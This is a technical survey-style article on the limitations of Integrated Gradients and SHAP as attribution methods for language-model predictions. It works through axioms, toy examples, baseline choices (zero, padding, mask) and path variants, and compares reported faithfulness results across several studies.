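# Limitations of Integrated Gradients and SHAP as explanations of single predictions in language models

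## What Integrated Gradients and SHAP compute for a piece of text

Integrated Gradients and SHAP are feature attribution methods, which try to explain single predictions. Each method divides one output of a trained model among the parts of the input, giving each part a number, its attribution score, for how much it contributed. When the input is text, the parts are words or pieces of words. Software usually shows the scores as a heat-map, with one colour for words that raised the output and another for words that lowered it.

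Sundararajan, Taly and Yan introduced Integrated Gradients at Google in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (2017), and Lundberg and Lee introduced SHAP (SHapley Additive exPlanations) at the University of Washington in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (2017). Both methods work on an existing model without changing it. Researchers still use Integrated Gradients on language. *Application of integrated gradients explainability to sociopsychological semantic markers* (2025) applies it to a text classifier based on the language model RoBERTa, and *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) applies it to a model that learned to fill in masked words. The meaning of a score depends on how the method computes it, and several steps of the computation require a choice.

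### From a sentence to a number

A classifier that sorts film reviews into positive and negative might receive the review "The plot is thin but the acting is superb". A program first splits the review into tokens, the units of text that a language model processes. It usually keeps common words whole and splits rare ones into several tokens. Each token has an embedding, a vector of several hundred or several thousand numbers learned in training. The classifier does arithmetic on these vectors to produce a logit, a raw score for the class "positive" that can take any value. The logistic function $p = 1/(1+e^{-z})$ turns a logit $z$ into a probability $p$, so a logit of 2 becomes 0.88 and a logit of 6 becomes 0.998. A classifier with more than two classes produces one logit per class.

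An attribution method explains one of these numbers, which the user chooses. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* attributes a logit, and *Did the Model Understand the Question?* (2018), an early application to question-answering systems, attributes a probability. The scores are in the units of the chosen output, so a score of 0.3 means something different for a logit than for a probability. Let $F$ be the chosen output and $x$ be all the embedding numbers of the sentence, joined into one vector.

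The gradient of $F$ gives, for each number in $x$, the rate at which the output changes when that number changes slightly. Every deep-learning library can compute gradients because training a neural network requires them, so they are a natural first attempt at an attribution. An older method takes the gradient at the actual input and averages its absolute values over the dimensions of each token's embedding. *Exploring the Role of BERT Token Representations to Explain Sentence Probing Results* (2021) points out that this average shows how sensitive the output is to small changes in a token, but not whether the token raised or lowered the output.

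### Where the plain gradient fails

The gradient has a worse problem, which Sundararajan and colleagues illustrate with a network of one input:

$$f(x) = 1 - \mathrm{ReLU}(1 - x)$$

ReLU, a common building block of neural networks, returns its input if the input is positive and zero otherwise. The function $f$ therefore rises in a straight line from 0 at $x = 0$ to 1 at $x = 1$ and stays at 1 after that. If the actual input is 2 and the reference input is 0, the output changes from 0 to 1 between them, and $x$ is the only possible cause. But $f$ is flat at $x = 2$, so its gradient there is zero and the gradient method attributes none of the change to $x$.

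This is usually called saturation. It occurs in a text classifier whenever the classifier is confident and the user explains the probability. The slope of the logistic function is $p(1-p)$, which is about 0.0025 at a logit of 6, so each token's gradient is about 400 times smaller for the probability than for the logit. *Gradients of Counterfactuals* (2016), a forerunner of the 2017 paper, reports saturation in an LSTM, a type of recurrent network that was then standard for language modelling. The gradients were too small relative to the prediction scores to make much sense of. Integrated Gradients, applied to the same model, attributed the prediction of "than" mainly to the preceding word "more". Saturation comes from a flat stretch in the function, so it can occur in other architectures too.

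### Integrated Gradients

Integrated Gradients avoids the flat spot by collecting gradients over a whole series of inputs. The user supplies a baseline $x'$, a reference input that stands for "no information". The method then moves in a straight line from $x'$ to $x$, adds up the gradient along the way, and multiplies by the distance covered. For the $i$-th number in the input:

$$\mathrm{IG}_i(x) = (x_i - x'_i)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial F\big(x' + \alpha(x - x')\big)}{\partial x_i}\, d\alpha$$

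In the saturated example, the path runs through the points $2\alpha$ as $\alpha$ goes from 0 to 1. The slope is 1 for the first half of the path and 0 for the second, so the integral is 1/2. Multiplying this by the distance, 2, gives a score of 1, which equals the change in the output.

No computer evaluates the integral exactly for a real network. The standard approximation takes $m$ evenly spaced points and averages the gradients there:

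$$\mathrm{IG}_i(x) \approx (x_i - x'_i)\,\frac{1}{m}\sum_{k=1}^{m} \frac{\partial F\big(x' + \tfrac{k}{m}(x - x')\big)}{\partial x_i}$$

With five steps on the toy function, two of the five points fall on the slope and the score is 0.8. With 25 steps, the score is 0.96. The scores should sum to $F(x) - F(x')$, so a user can measure the error and raise the number of steps, $m$, until the error is acceptable. Sundararajan and colleagues recommend this check and found that 20 to 300 steps usually brought the sum within 5 per cent of $F(x) - F(x')$, though a highly nonlinear translation system required 100 to 1,000.

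Integrated Gradients gives one score for every dimension of every token's embedding, which is too many to read. To get one score per token, practitioners add up the scores across the token's embedding, as *Incorporating Priors with Feature Attribution on Text Classification* (2019) and *Discretized Integrated Gradients for Explaining Language Models* (2021) both describe. This sum equals the dot product of the average gradient along the path and the difference between the token's embedding and the baseline embedding. A token's score may be near zero because every dimension's score is small, or because large positive and negative scores cancel.

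The baseline for text might be an all-zero vector, the embedding of a padding or mask token, or an average embedding, and the scores depend on which one is used.

### The Shapley value and SHAP

SHAP starts from a problem in economics. Several players produce something together, and the question is how to divide the proceeds (or the bill). Lloyd Shapley's answer, from 1953, imagines the players joining one at a time in random order. Each newcomer changes the total by some amount, and a player's Shapley value is the average of that amount over all possible orders. With $N$ the set of $n$ players and $v(S)$ the total that a group $S$ achieves on its own, the value of player $i$ is

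$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq N\setminus\{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-1)!}{n!}\,\big[v(S\cup\{i\}) - v(S)\big]$$

The term in brackets is what $i$ adds to the group $S$. The fraction in front is the probability that exactly the members of $S$ come before $i$ in a random order.

For a text, the players are the tokens and the total is the model's output. Suppose a classifier reads "not bad". Its logit for "positive" is 0 with neither word present, −1 with "not" alone, −3 with "bad" alone and 1 with both. If "not" is added first, it changes the logit by −1, and "bad" then changes it by +2. If "bad" is added first, it changes the logit by −3, and "not" then changes it by +4. Averaging over the two orders gives "not" a score of 1.5 and "bad" a score of −0.5. The scores sum to 1, the full change in the logit.

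The function $v$, which gives the output when only some of the words are present, is the value function, and here the analogy with the game needs help, because a language model has no setting for "word absent". Lundberg and Lee define SHAP values as the Shapley values of a conditional expectation:

$$v(S) = E\big[F(z) \mid z_S = x_S\big]$$

The value $v(S)$ is the average output over all inputs $z$ that agree with the actual input on the features in $S$. Practical versions replace this average with something easier to compute, and the replacement affects the scores. For instance, *More Than Words* (2021) simulates dropping a token by replacing it with the vocabulary's "unknown" token.

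The other difficulty is the amount of computation. The nine words of the film review have 512 subsets, and twenty tokens have over a million. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026), a survey of the mathematics behind these methods, puts the practical limit for exact computation at about twenty features, so SHAP values for longer text are estimated. KernelSHAP samples subsets of features, runs the model on each, and fits a weighted linear regression whose coefficients would equal the Shapley values if the sample covered every subset. GradientSHAP averages Integrated Gradients over many baselines by taking gradients at random points between baseline and input. According to *attribution algorithms* by Captum, a software library for attribution, the result approximates SHAP values if the features are independent and the explanation is linear between the baseline and the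 input.

### The axioms

An attribution method divides a model's single output among the $n$ tokens of a sentence, giving each token a score. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) observe in *Gradient based Feature Attribution in Explainable AI* that infinitely many sets of scores fit, and no one has the true scores to compare them against. Sundararajan and colleagues turned to axioms for a related reason. In every empirical test they could think of, a bad result might come from the attribution method, the model, or the strange inputs that the test created. An axiom is a property that a method can be proved to have or lack. Six axioms recur in this literature.

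- Completeness: the scores add up to the output at the input minus the output at the baseline. Game theorists know this property as efficiency, and Lundberg and Lee use a version of it that they call local accuracy.
- Sensitivity: if the input and the baseline differ in one feature only, and the outputs differ, that feature gets a non-zero score. The plain gradient fails this, as the saturated function shows.
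- Dummy: a feature on which the output never depends gets a score of zero.
- Linearity: if a model is a weighted sum of two other models, its scores are the same weighted sum of theirs.
- Symmetry: if swapping two features never changes the output, and the two have equal values in the input and equal values in the baseline, they get equal scores.
- Implementation invariance: two models that give the same output for every possible input get the same scores, however different they are inside.

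Integrated Gradients satisfies all six properties on a suitably smooth model, as does the Shapley value when absent features take their baseline values. Some of these guarantees are narrower than they sound. Completeness implies sensitivity when only one feature differs from the baseline, but Sarpong and Commey note that when several differ, it guarantees only that at least one of them gets a non-zero score. Several features nearly always differ when the baseline replaces every word in a sentence.

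Lundberg and Lee also proposed Deep SHAP, a fast approximation that works through a network layer by layer. It can violate implementation invariance by giving different attributions to networks that compute the same function. Sundararajan and Najmi (2020) show this by hand in *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation*, using the product $x_1x_2x_3$ with all three inputs at 1 and all baselines at 0. If a network multiplies $x_1$ and $x_2$ first, Deep SHAP gives them 1/4 each and gives $x_3$ 1/2. If a network multiplies $x_2$ and $x_3$ first, Deep SHAP gives $x_1$ 1/2. The Shapley value of the function is 1/3 for each input.

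SHAP owes much of its reputation to a uniqueness theorem. Lundberg and Lee state that only the Shapley values satisfy local accuracy, missingness (an absent feature gets zero) and consistency (if a model changes so that a feature contributes at least as much as before, regardless of which other features are present, its score does not fall). They treat symmetry as redundant, but Sundararajan and Najmi show that it is needed, with a counterexample that carries over easily to text. Their rule adds the features in one fixed order, say from left to right, and gives each the change it causes. This rule satisfies all three properties, yet on "not bad" it yields −1 for "not" and 2 for "bad", where the Shapley values were 1.5 and −0.5. Requiring symmetry forces the scores to be averaged over orders. Even with symmetry added, the theorem singles out one set of scores only after somebody has chosen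 the value function.

### Two complete answers to one question

The axioms also allow Integrated Gradients and the Shapley value to disagree. Sundararajan and colleagues give the example of $\min(x_1, x_2)$ at the input $(1, 3)$ with baseline $(0, 0)$, where the output rises from 0 to 1.

Integrated Gradients follows the points $(\alpha, 3\alpha)$. Along that line $x_1$ is the smaller feature, so the output equals $x_1$. The gradient is therefore 1 for $x_1$ and 0 for $x_2$, and the scores are also 1 and 0. The Shapley calculation switches the features on one at a time. The first one switched on leaves the output at 0, because the other feature is still 0, so the second gets credit for the whole increase. Averaging over the two orders gives each feature a score of 1/2.

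Both pairs of scores add up to 1, so completeness gives no reason to prefer either. Sundararajan and colleagues, who proposed Integrated Gradients, write that a preference for either result seems "somewhat subjective". The gap between the two methods is often smaller. For $(x_1 + x_2)^3$ at $(5, 1)$, Sundararajan and Najmi calculate scores of 180 and 36 with Integrated Gradients, and 170 and 46 with the Shapley value.

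The two methods are closely related. If we split each feature into many small pieces and add up the Shapley values of its pieces, the result for a smooth function approaches Integrated Gradients as the pieces shrink. This happens because adding the pieces in random order traces a path that approaches the straight line from baseline to input. Sundararajan and Najmi show that for continuous inputs, infinitely many methods satisfy completeness, dummy, linearity and symmetry, so singling out one method requires further axioms. For Integrated Gradients, the distinguishing axiom is proportionality, under which the scores are proportional to the feature values if the output depends only on the sum of the features and the baseline is zero (for example, scores of 180 and 36 for feature values of 5 and 1). For the Shapley value with a baseline, it is demand monotonicity, under which raising a feature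 never lowers its score if the output never falls as that feature rises. Neither axiom seems compelling enough to settle the choice between the methods.

How well the scores for $x_2$ predict the effect of changing it depends on the change. Raising $x_2$ from 3 to 4 leaves the minimum at 1, which fits the Integrated Gradients score of 0 but fits poorly with the score of 1/2. Setting $x_2$ back to 0 lowers the minimum by 1, which neither score predicts.

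### Faithful, plausible, and useful for what

A reader who sees "superb" in bright green and "thin" in red will probably find the heat-map convincing because a person would pick those words, whether or not the model relied on them. In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) distinguish plausibility, how convincing an explanation is to people, from faithfulness, how accurately it reflects the process by which the model reached its output. They describe an imaginary system that highlights random content words when the model is right and random punctuation when it is wrong. Users would make better decisions because nice-looking explanations would accompany correct answers, but none of the highlights would reflect how the model reached its answers. Jacovi and Goldberg therefore argue that neither human ratings of explanations nor users' performance can measure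 faithfulness.

They also argue that faithfulness should be treated as a matter of degree, not as all or nothing. An explanation that reduces a large network to one number per token must lose information, so anyone who looks for a counterexample will find one. It is more useful to establish how faithful a method is for particular models, tasks and inputs. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) adopts this view for a different kind of explanation.

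How faithful the scores need to be depends on their use. Someone looking for a suspicious cue needs little faithfulness. When Sundararajan and colleagues applied Integrated Gradients to a classifier that sorted questions by the type of answer they called for, the scores suggested that "charles" was a trigger for the yes/no class in a question about the basketball player Charles Oakley. A developer can test this lead on other questions containing the name, and if it is wrong, they will have lost an hour's work.

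Sarpong and Commey warn against reading a word's score as the causal effect of changing the word. In the invented "not bad" classifier, deleting "bad" lowers the logit from 1 to −1, even though its score of −0.5 suggests that the review would look more positive without it. The score correctly averages the effects of adding "bad" first and adding it when "not" is already present, but only the second matches the deletion. *Did the Model Understand the Question?* therefore checks its attributions by altering the questions and rerunning the models.

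Auditing a decision is the most demanding use, because often no such check follows. Jacovi and Goldberg describe a judge who sees a model's prediction that a defendant will reoffend, together with an explanation, and takes the explanation to be the model's actual reasoning. In that case, a plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst outcome. Even a faithful explanation has to fit the question. Sundararajan and Najmi suggest explaining a loan refusal to an applicant with a baseline that matches her on everything she cannot change, such as her age, so that the scores cover only what she could act on. Age then receives a score of exactly zero, whatever part it played in the refusal, so an auditor checking the same scores for age discrimination would find no sign of it.

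## How the baseline and the path change Integrated Gradients scores

Integrated Gradients divides up the difference between the model's outputs for the actual sentence and for the baseline. The score for a word such as "superb" is therefore relative to the baseline, and a new baseline can change it even if the model and the sentence stay the same. The path from the baseline to the sentence can also change the score. Text has no obvious counterpart to the black picture, which looks like an easy choice of baseline for images because it contains no objects.

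### What a baseline has to do

Sundararajan and colleagues want the model's output at the baseline to be close to zero, so that a reader can treat the scores as shares of the output for the actual sentence. They also want the baseline to contain no signal, because an input that contains signal can also produce a near-zero output. For example, someone could imperceptibly alter a photograph of a microscope until a network's output for "elephant" is zero. If that picture were the baseline, the scores for a photograph of an elephant would partly describe the microscope.

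If a two-class sentiment classifier gives "positive" a probability near zero, it is confident that the review is negative, so a baseline with that output is not neutral. Hentschel (2026), in *Canonical Integrated Gradients*, proposes that the baseline's output should instead match the prediction a model would make without any information about the case. For a classifier, this is the share of each class in the data. If half of all reviews are positive, the neutral probability is 0.5 and the neutral logit is 0.

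An image network can receive a black image in normal use, and people also see that image as empty. A sentence with all its words deleted can't serve as a baseline in the same way, because Integrated Gradients needs a baseline with one embedding for each token in the original sentence. The embeddings in the model's vocabulary all belong to words, pieces of words, or special tokens, such as those that mark the end of a sentence.

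### Different scores from equally neutral baselines

Suppose an input has two features and the model multiplies them, so that $f(x_1, x_2) = x_1x_2$. At the input (2, 2) the output is 4. The output is 0 at (0, 0), (1, 0) and (2, 0), so all three meet the requirement that the output at the baseline be near zero, but the Integrated Gradients scores differ depending on which one is used.

| Baseline | Path, for α from 0 to 1 | Score of $x_1$ | Score of $x_2$ |
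|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | (2α, 2α) | 2 | 2 |
| (1, 0) | (1 + α, 2α) | 1 | 3 |
| (2, 0) | (2, 2α) | 0 | 4 |

In the middle row, the gradient for $x_1$ is $x_2$, which averages 1 along the path. Since $x_1$ changes by 1, its score is 1. The gradient for $x_2$ is $x_1$, which averages 1.5, and $x_2$ changes by 2, so its score is 3. Each pair of scores adds up to 4, so checking completeness can't detect that the scores have changed.

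The output is 0 everywhere on both axes. Hentschel points out that a nonlinear model usually gives its neutral prediction for many inputs, so requiring a neutral prediction does not determine a single baseline. He proposes using real inputs from the data as baselines and averaging the Integrated Gradients scores, with more weight on baselines whose predictions are close to neutral. He tests this on simulated data, images of digits and house prices, but not on text.

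A second problem, shown in the last row of the table, is that a feature scores zero when it has the same value in the baseline as in the input, however much the model depends on it, because its value doesn't change along the path. Sturmfels, Lundberg and Lee (2020), in *Visualizing the Impact of Feature Attribution Baselines*, give a medical example. A model has learned that very low blood sugar is dangerous, and a patient's recorded level is 0, which would be fatal. With an all-zero baseline, blood sugar gets a score of 0. With a black baseline, black pixels also score zero, even if they make up the object in the picture.

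Integrated Gradients gives a score of zero to any word that is the same in the input and the baseline. For example, if the input is "The plot is thin but the acting is superb" and the baseline replaces "superb" with "dull", every word except "superb" scores zero. This is sensible if the question is how the two sentences differ, but it is a poor explanation of the review as a whole. Aghababaei and colleagues use the rule deliberately in *Application of integrated gradients explainability to sociopsychological semantic markers*, where they leave the special tokens at the start and end of the text unchanged in the baseline so that these tokens receive no share of the output.

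### The candidates for text

Sundararajan and colleagues chose the all-zero embedding vector as the baseline. They concede that it is not a valid input to a text model, but argue that it works because training tends to give unimportant words embeddings with small norms (lengths). In the limit, they reason, an unimportant word would have an embedding of zero.

No measurements of norms are reported to support the argument, and measurements would settle only part of the question. A token's embedding has the same norm in every sentence, but the token's importance varies. "Not" may decide the verdict in one review and be irrelevant in the next. Even if every unimportant word did have a short vector, a model could still respond strangely to a zero vector, which it has never received.

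The effect of a zero baseline also depends on the model's architecture. The text models in the 2017 paper were a convolutional classifier and an LSTM translation system. A convolutional filter multiplies the embedding by a set of weights, so a zero vector contributes nothing. Many transformers, the architecture behind current language models, rescale each token's vector to a standard size, so a short vector does not necessarily have a weak effect. Sarpong and Commey call the zero baseline "often pathological", though their example is dark pixels.

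When software processes several sentences at once, it fills out the shorter ones with padding tokens. The model usually ignores those positions, so it has little chance to learn what the padding embedding means. Enguehard (2023), in *Sequential Integrated Gradients*, argues that an untrained embedding could lie close to some words and far from others, which would distort the scores when it serves as the baseline. Sinha Roy and Kundu (2024), in *Uniform Discretized Integrated Gradients*, suspect instead that training does alter the padding embedding. Neither account gives much reason to think the embedding represents "no information".

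The mask token is a better-justified baseline. BERT and similar models are trained to predict words that a mask token has replaced, so they have a trained embedding for a position whose word is unknown. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* uses this baseline for a diffusion language model, which is trained to predict masked tokens at every position. BERT's training hides only about 15 per cent of the tokens at a time, so a sentence made entirely of masks is still unlike its training inputs, and even more unlike those of a BERT classifier later trained on whole reviews. A mask also leads the model to predict the missing word from its neighbours, which is not quite the same as having no word there. Autoregressive models, which predict each token from the ones before it, normally have no mask token, and *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* points out that zero vectors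 and padding are both unlike the inputs these models were trained on.

*Will You Find These Shortcuts?* (2021) lists two further baselines, the embedding of the unknown-word token and the average embedding. The unknown-word token stands for words outside the vocabulary. It rarely appears in the input of models that split rare words into pieces, so its embedding may have had little training. The average embedding lies in the middle of the model's embeddings, but Sarpong and Commey note that an average can be highly atypical of the data it summarises. The output at the average input also need not equal the average output, so this baseline may not be neutral.

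Expected Gradients gives up on finding a single baseline. It draws baselines $x'$ from a distribution $D$, usually the training data, and averages the resulting scores:

$$\mathrm{EG}_i(x) = E_{x' \sim D,\ \alpha \sim U(0,1)}\left[(x_i - x'_i)\,\frac{\partial F\big(x' + \alpha(x - x')\big)}{\partial x_i}\right]$$

Each sample takes one baseline and one random point on the path from it, as in GradientSHAP. The scores add up to the output minus the average output over the baselines. A feature now scores zero for matching the baseline only if it matches every baseline in the distribution. According to *FRInGe* (2026), the averaging makes scores more stable in practice. However, the method converges more slowly, and Sturmfels and colleagues ask whether it only postpones the problem of choosing a baseline, since the user must now choose a distribution. In the $x_1x_2$ example, the scores are 1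 and 3 if the three baselines have equal weights, and they change with the weights. The method is also harder to apply to text, because training sentences differ in length and words in the same position in different sentences have no particular relation to each other.

### Comparing baselines by experiment

Sturmfels and colleagues compared baselines on 1,000 images that Inception V4, an object-recognition network, had classified correctly. They removed the highest-scoring pixels and measured how far the network's output for the correct class fell. Averages over training images or over uniform random noise did better than most alternatives. A blurred copy of the image also did well, especially when the test removed pixels by blurring them. When the test instead removed a box around the centre of the scores, all the baselines did about equally well, only slightly better than random scores.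 Sturmfels and colleagues declined to name a best baseline.

*Entropy-Regularized Integrated Gradients for Stable Feature Attribution* (2026) tests twelve baselines on image data and finds that their effects on the stability of the scores depend on the model. On the vision model EVA-02, a baseline made by shuffling blocks of the image ranked first of the twelve on one measure of faithfulness and last on two others.

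The studies of text also mostly use deletion tests. Their most common measure is comprehensiveness, which is how much the probability of the predicted class falls when the highest-scoring words, usually the top 20 per cent, are removed. A larger fall counts as better. Sufficiency is how much the probability falls when only those words remain, so a smaller fall counts as better. A third measure, log-odds, is the change in the logarithm of the probability when the top words are replaced. A later section discusses the weaknesses of these tests.

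Enguehard ran Integrated Gradients with padding and mask baselines on three models from 2018 and 2019 (BERT, DistilBERT and RoBERTa), each trained to classify film reviews from three datasets. The mask baseline did much better. For DistilBERT, comprehensiveness rose from 0.251 with padding to 0.445 with the mask on SST2, a set of single sentences from reviews, and from 0.186 to 0.534 on the longer IMDB reviews.

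The log-odds scores for the padding and mask baselines may not be directly comparable. Enguehard also tested Gradient × Input, which multiplies the gradient by the embedding and uses no baseline, so its scores should be the same in both sets of results. Its comprehensiveness for BERT on SST2 stays at 0.092, but its log-odds go from −0.454 in the padding results to −0.263 in the mask results. The log-odds test seems to have changed along with the baseline, probably because it used a different token to replace the deleted words. The comprehensiveness scores are therefore safer evidence, and they were better with the mask baseline for all three models on all three datasets.

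Aghababaei and colleagues (2025) came to nearly the opposite conclusion, finding that the choice of baseline made little difference. Their model was BERTAgent, a version of RoBERTa that rates how strongly a text expresses agency, meaning the pursuit of goals. They compared zero, mask, padding and average embeddings, with 300 steps along the path, on between 300 and 1,600 short texts from each of four sources (tweets about COVID-19, IMDB sentences, stories about verbal aggression and very short tweets). Mask was consistently the worst on comprehensiveness and sufficiency, by a small but statistically significant margin, and the other three were about equal.

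They preferred the zero vector, largely because it gave the model output closest to zero for texts of almost every length. This is the best support for the zero baseline in these studies, but it does not test the explanation about small norms. Sinha Roy and Kundu also measured the output at the baseline, but only for masks and padding. At 100 tokens, the output was 0.07 for masks and 1.12 for padding. At one token, the two were almost equal, at 1.36 and 1.40.

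The mask baseline did well in the 2023 study and badly in the 2025 study. Both studies include RoBERTa, so the architecture alone cannot explain the difference. But one study classified sentiment while the other predicted a graded rating, and the 2025 study ranked words by the absolute size of their scores. Any of these differences could matter, and neither study tests them separately. Anyone explaining a new model would do well to try several baselines on it. *Will You Find These Shortcuts?* also compares zero and mask baselines, but it does so by planting words that are known to decide the output, so its results belong with the other experiments of that kind.

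### Points on the path that match no word

Even with a fixed baseline, the scores depend on the path. In the $x_1x_2$ example with baseline (0, 0), the straight path gives scores of 2 and 2. A path that raises $x_1$ to 2 before raising $x_2$ gives $x_1$ a score of 0, because the output stays at 0 while $x_1$ changes, and gives $x_2$ a score of 4.

The straight path from the baseline to the input passes through vectors that are not the embedding of any token. A vocabulary of 30,000 tokens is only 30,000 isolated points in a space of several hundred dimensions. Halfway along the path from a padding baseline to the film review, the vector in the last position is the midpoint between the embeddings of "superb" and the padding token, and no word has that embedding. The same is true of the other eight positions, so Integrated Gradients takes the gradients of the model's output for an input of nine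 vectors that do not represent words.

Sarpong and Commey note that the early part of a path from a zero baseline can lie outside the region that the data cover, where training does not constrain the gradients. This part may contribute most to the score. In the image experiments of Sturmfels and colleagues, the output rose steeply near the baseline and then levelled off, so most of the score came from the points least like a real image. Text models whose output levels off early in the path would have the same problem.

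*Jacobian Scopes* (2026) reports the problem in large language models. It compares its own gradient method, which uses the gradient at the actual input, with a version that integrates along a path from zero. It concludes that the unfamiliar part of the path distorts the scores and that Integrated Gradients performs poorly for these models. However, the integrated version uses the length of each token's vector of scores, while practitioners usually add the scores up, so the paper does not quite test Integrated Gradients as most people use it.

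Some evidence suggests that the space between words is less chaotic than this implies. *Language Models Are Implicitly Continuous* (2025) tests language models on embeddings that lie between those of two words. The models still classify a mixture of "cats" and "dogs" as an animal, and their answer to whether it meows depends on where the mixture lies between the two words. When asked to repeat a mixture of "apples" and "bananas", a model produced no unrelated word, so the mixture was not simply being treated as some third word. These experiments mixed two related words within an ordinary sentence. A path between a word and the zero vector, along which every other word also changes, is a harder case.

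The mask baseline may help here. In training, each position is either masked or filled, but the intermediate points on the path from this baseline are blends of the two. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* therefore seems to overstate the case when it describes the path as running through states that the model was trained on.

### Discretized Integrated Gradients

Sanyal and Ren proposed the first of three repairs in *Discretized Integrated Gradients for Explaining Language Models* (2021). Their path starts at the input word and works back towards the baseline, bending to pass close to real words.

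1. Find the nearest neighbours of the current word in the vocabulary.
2. Choose one of them as an anchor. The "greedy" rule picks the neighbour that needs the smallest adjustment in step 3. The "max-count" rule picks the one with the most dimensions already lying between the current word and the baseline.
3. Adjust the anchor. Keep every dimension that lies between the current word and the baseline, and set each of the others to the current word's value, moved a fraction $1/m$ of the way towards the baseline, where $m$ is the number of steps.
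4. Use the adjusted vector as the next point on the path, make the anchor the new current word, and repeat.

The score is then the sum of each point's gradient times the distance to the next point. Step 3 makes each dimension move in only one direction, which Sanyal and Ren considered necessary for approximating the integral. Enguehard disputes this and shows that a more general kind of integral does not require it.

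Sanyal and Ren tested the method on the same three models and three datasets that Enguehard later used, with padding as the baseline. They report better results than earlier methods in eight of the nine combinations of model and dataset, all except RoBERTa on IMDB. For DistilBERT on SST2, comprehensiveness rose from 0.248 with the straight path to 0.310 with the new method. Not every measure improved in those eight combinations. For RoBERTa on Rotten Tomatoes, another set of film reviews, comprehensiveness was 0.148, against 0.149 with the straight path. People who ranked the highlighted sentences also preferred the new method, which is evidence of plausibility, not faithfulness.

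It is unclear whether the gain comes from staying close to words. Sanyal and Ren measured the average distance from the points on each path to the nearest word and found that the new paths were closer. For DistilBERT on SST2, the distance fell from 0.344 to about 0.23. But this distance was only weakly linked to the log-odds results, with an average correlation of 0.32. For RoBERTa on IMDB, the correlation was −0.68, meaning that paths nearer to words did worse.

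Sanyal and Ren also tried anchors picked at random from the whole vocabulary. On IMDB with DistilBERT, the straight path had log-odds of −0.446, random anchors reached −0.834 and the best version of the method reached −0.878. Random anchors therefore achieved about nine-tenths of the best version's gain over the straight path. Sanyal and Ren take this as a sign that being near any word helps, and that choosing a related word helps a little more. Some other feature of the bent paths could equally be responsible.

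Bending the path also makes the approximation less accurate. Adding steps reduces the error on a straight path, but on a bent path it lengthens the path and increases the error, so Sanyal and Ren insert midpoints between neighbouring points. Three rounds of this cut the error from 4.9 to 1.9 per cent for DistilBERT on SST2, but the log-odds became slightly worse.

### Sequential Integrated Gradients

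Enguehard instead objects that changing all the words at once could produce a sentence with another meaning, even if each point lay close to a word. Sequential Integrated Gradients therefore changes one word at a time. To score "superb", it keeps the first eight words of the review as they are and moves only the last position, in a straight line from the mask embedding to "superb". It repeats this for every other word, adds up the scores across each word's embedding, and divides all the totals by a common factor.

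In Sequential Integrated Gradients, each word has its own path, and Enguehard notes that completeness holds on that path. Before the final division, a word's total therefore equals the output for the full sentence minus the output with that word masked. Two runs of the model give this number exactly, without a path or gradients. Apart from errors in approximating the integral, the method ranks words by how much the output changes when each one is masked alone.

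The scores from this method may not add up to the change in the output, as the invented "not bad" classifier shows. If a mask counts as an absent word, masking "not" lowers the logit from 1 to −3 and masking "bad" lowers it from 1 to −1, so the scores are 4 and 2. They add up to 6, although the two words together raise the logit only from 0 to 1. The method therefore loses completeness for the sentence as a whole. The next section covers this and other changes to the axioms.

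In Enguehard's tests with mask baselines, the sequential method beat ordinary Integrated Gradients on comprehensiveness in seven of nine combinations of model and dataset. Most of the gains were modest, such as the rise from 0.445 to 0.473 for DistilBERT on SST2. With padding baselines, the sequential method did better in all nine combinations, and by much larger margins, because ordinary Integrated Gradients did much worse with padding than with masks. The sequential method's scores are the effects of masking single words, so its success on deletion tests is not very surprising.

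When the same experiments used a mask baseline, ordinary Integrated Gradients beat the discretized method, proposed in 2021 as a repair, on comprehensiveness in all nine combinations. Even if the bent path helped with a padding baseline, it did not help with the better mask baseline.

The sequential method's running time grows with the number of words. On SST2, where sentences average about 25 words, 10 steps of the sequential method take about as much computation as 250 steps of the ordinary one, and still scored better for BERT (0.373 against 0.352). Scoring 2,000 IMDB reviews took about five days on one graphics card. Aghababaei and colleagues repeated the comparison in 2025 on the agency model, this time with zero baselines. They found no improvement except in comprehensiveness for texts of up to about 10 tokens, and the sequential method took about ten times as long. They left out the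 discretized method because it had not consistently improved results for RoBERTa in 2021.

### Uniform Discretized Integrated Gradients

In 2024, Sinha Roy and Kundu proposed another bent path, a uniform version of the discretized method. The original method moves from one neighbouring word to the next, so its points can cluster together or fall far from both the input word and the baseline. The uniform version starts with evenly spaced points on the straight line. For each point, it chooses an anchor from nearby words by the greedy or max-count rule, then adjusts it as before. This keeps the anchors fairly close to the line and spreads them along its whole length. They also replaced the padding baseline with a mask baseline.

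They tested BERT and DistilBERT on the three sets of film reviews, and BERT on SQuAD, a set of questions with passages that contain the answers. For DistilBERT on SST2, they report a comprehensiveness of 0.248 for ordinary Integrated Gradients, 0.301 for the discretized method and 0.389 for their own method. For the start of the answer in SQuAD, where the test removed half the tokens, the three figures were much closer, at 0.732, 0.724 and 0.742.

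Both the baseline and the path differ in these comparisons. The SST2 figures for ordinary Integrated Gradients are identical to those that Sanyal and Ren published in 2021 with a padding baseline, whereas the new method uses a mask baseline. Comparing the new method with Enguehard's results for ordinary Integrated Gradients with a mask baseline better shows the effect of the path. The table gives comprehensiveness on SST2, using the greedy version of the discretized method.

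| Method | Baseline | Reported by | DistilBERT | RoBERTa | BERT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated Gradients | padding | Sanyal and Ren | 0.248 | 0.222 | 0.237 |
| Discretized | padding | Sanyal and Ren | 0.310 | 0.218 | 0.292 |
| Integrated Gradients | padding | Enguehard | 0.251 | 0.227 | 0.235 |
| Integrated Gradients | mask | Enguehard | 0.445 | 0.405 | 0.345 |
| Discretized | mask | Enguehard | 0.384 | 0.263 | 0.287 |
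| Sequential | mask | Enguehard | 0.473 | 0.440 | 0.392 |
| Uniform Discretized | mask | Sinha Roy and Kundu | 0.389 | not tested | 0.293 |

Figures from different studies are not strictly comparable, but the two sets of results for Integrated Gradients with a padding baseline agree closely, so the set-ups were probably similar. If so, the straight path with a mask baseline did better than the uniform discretized path with the same baseline. On this dataset, changing the baseline token improved the results more than using either non-straight path.

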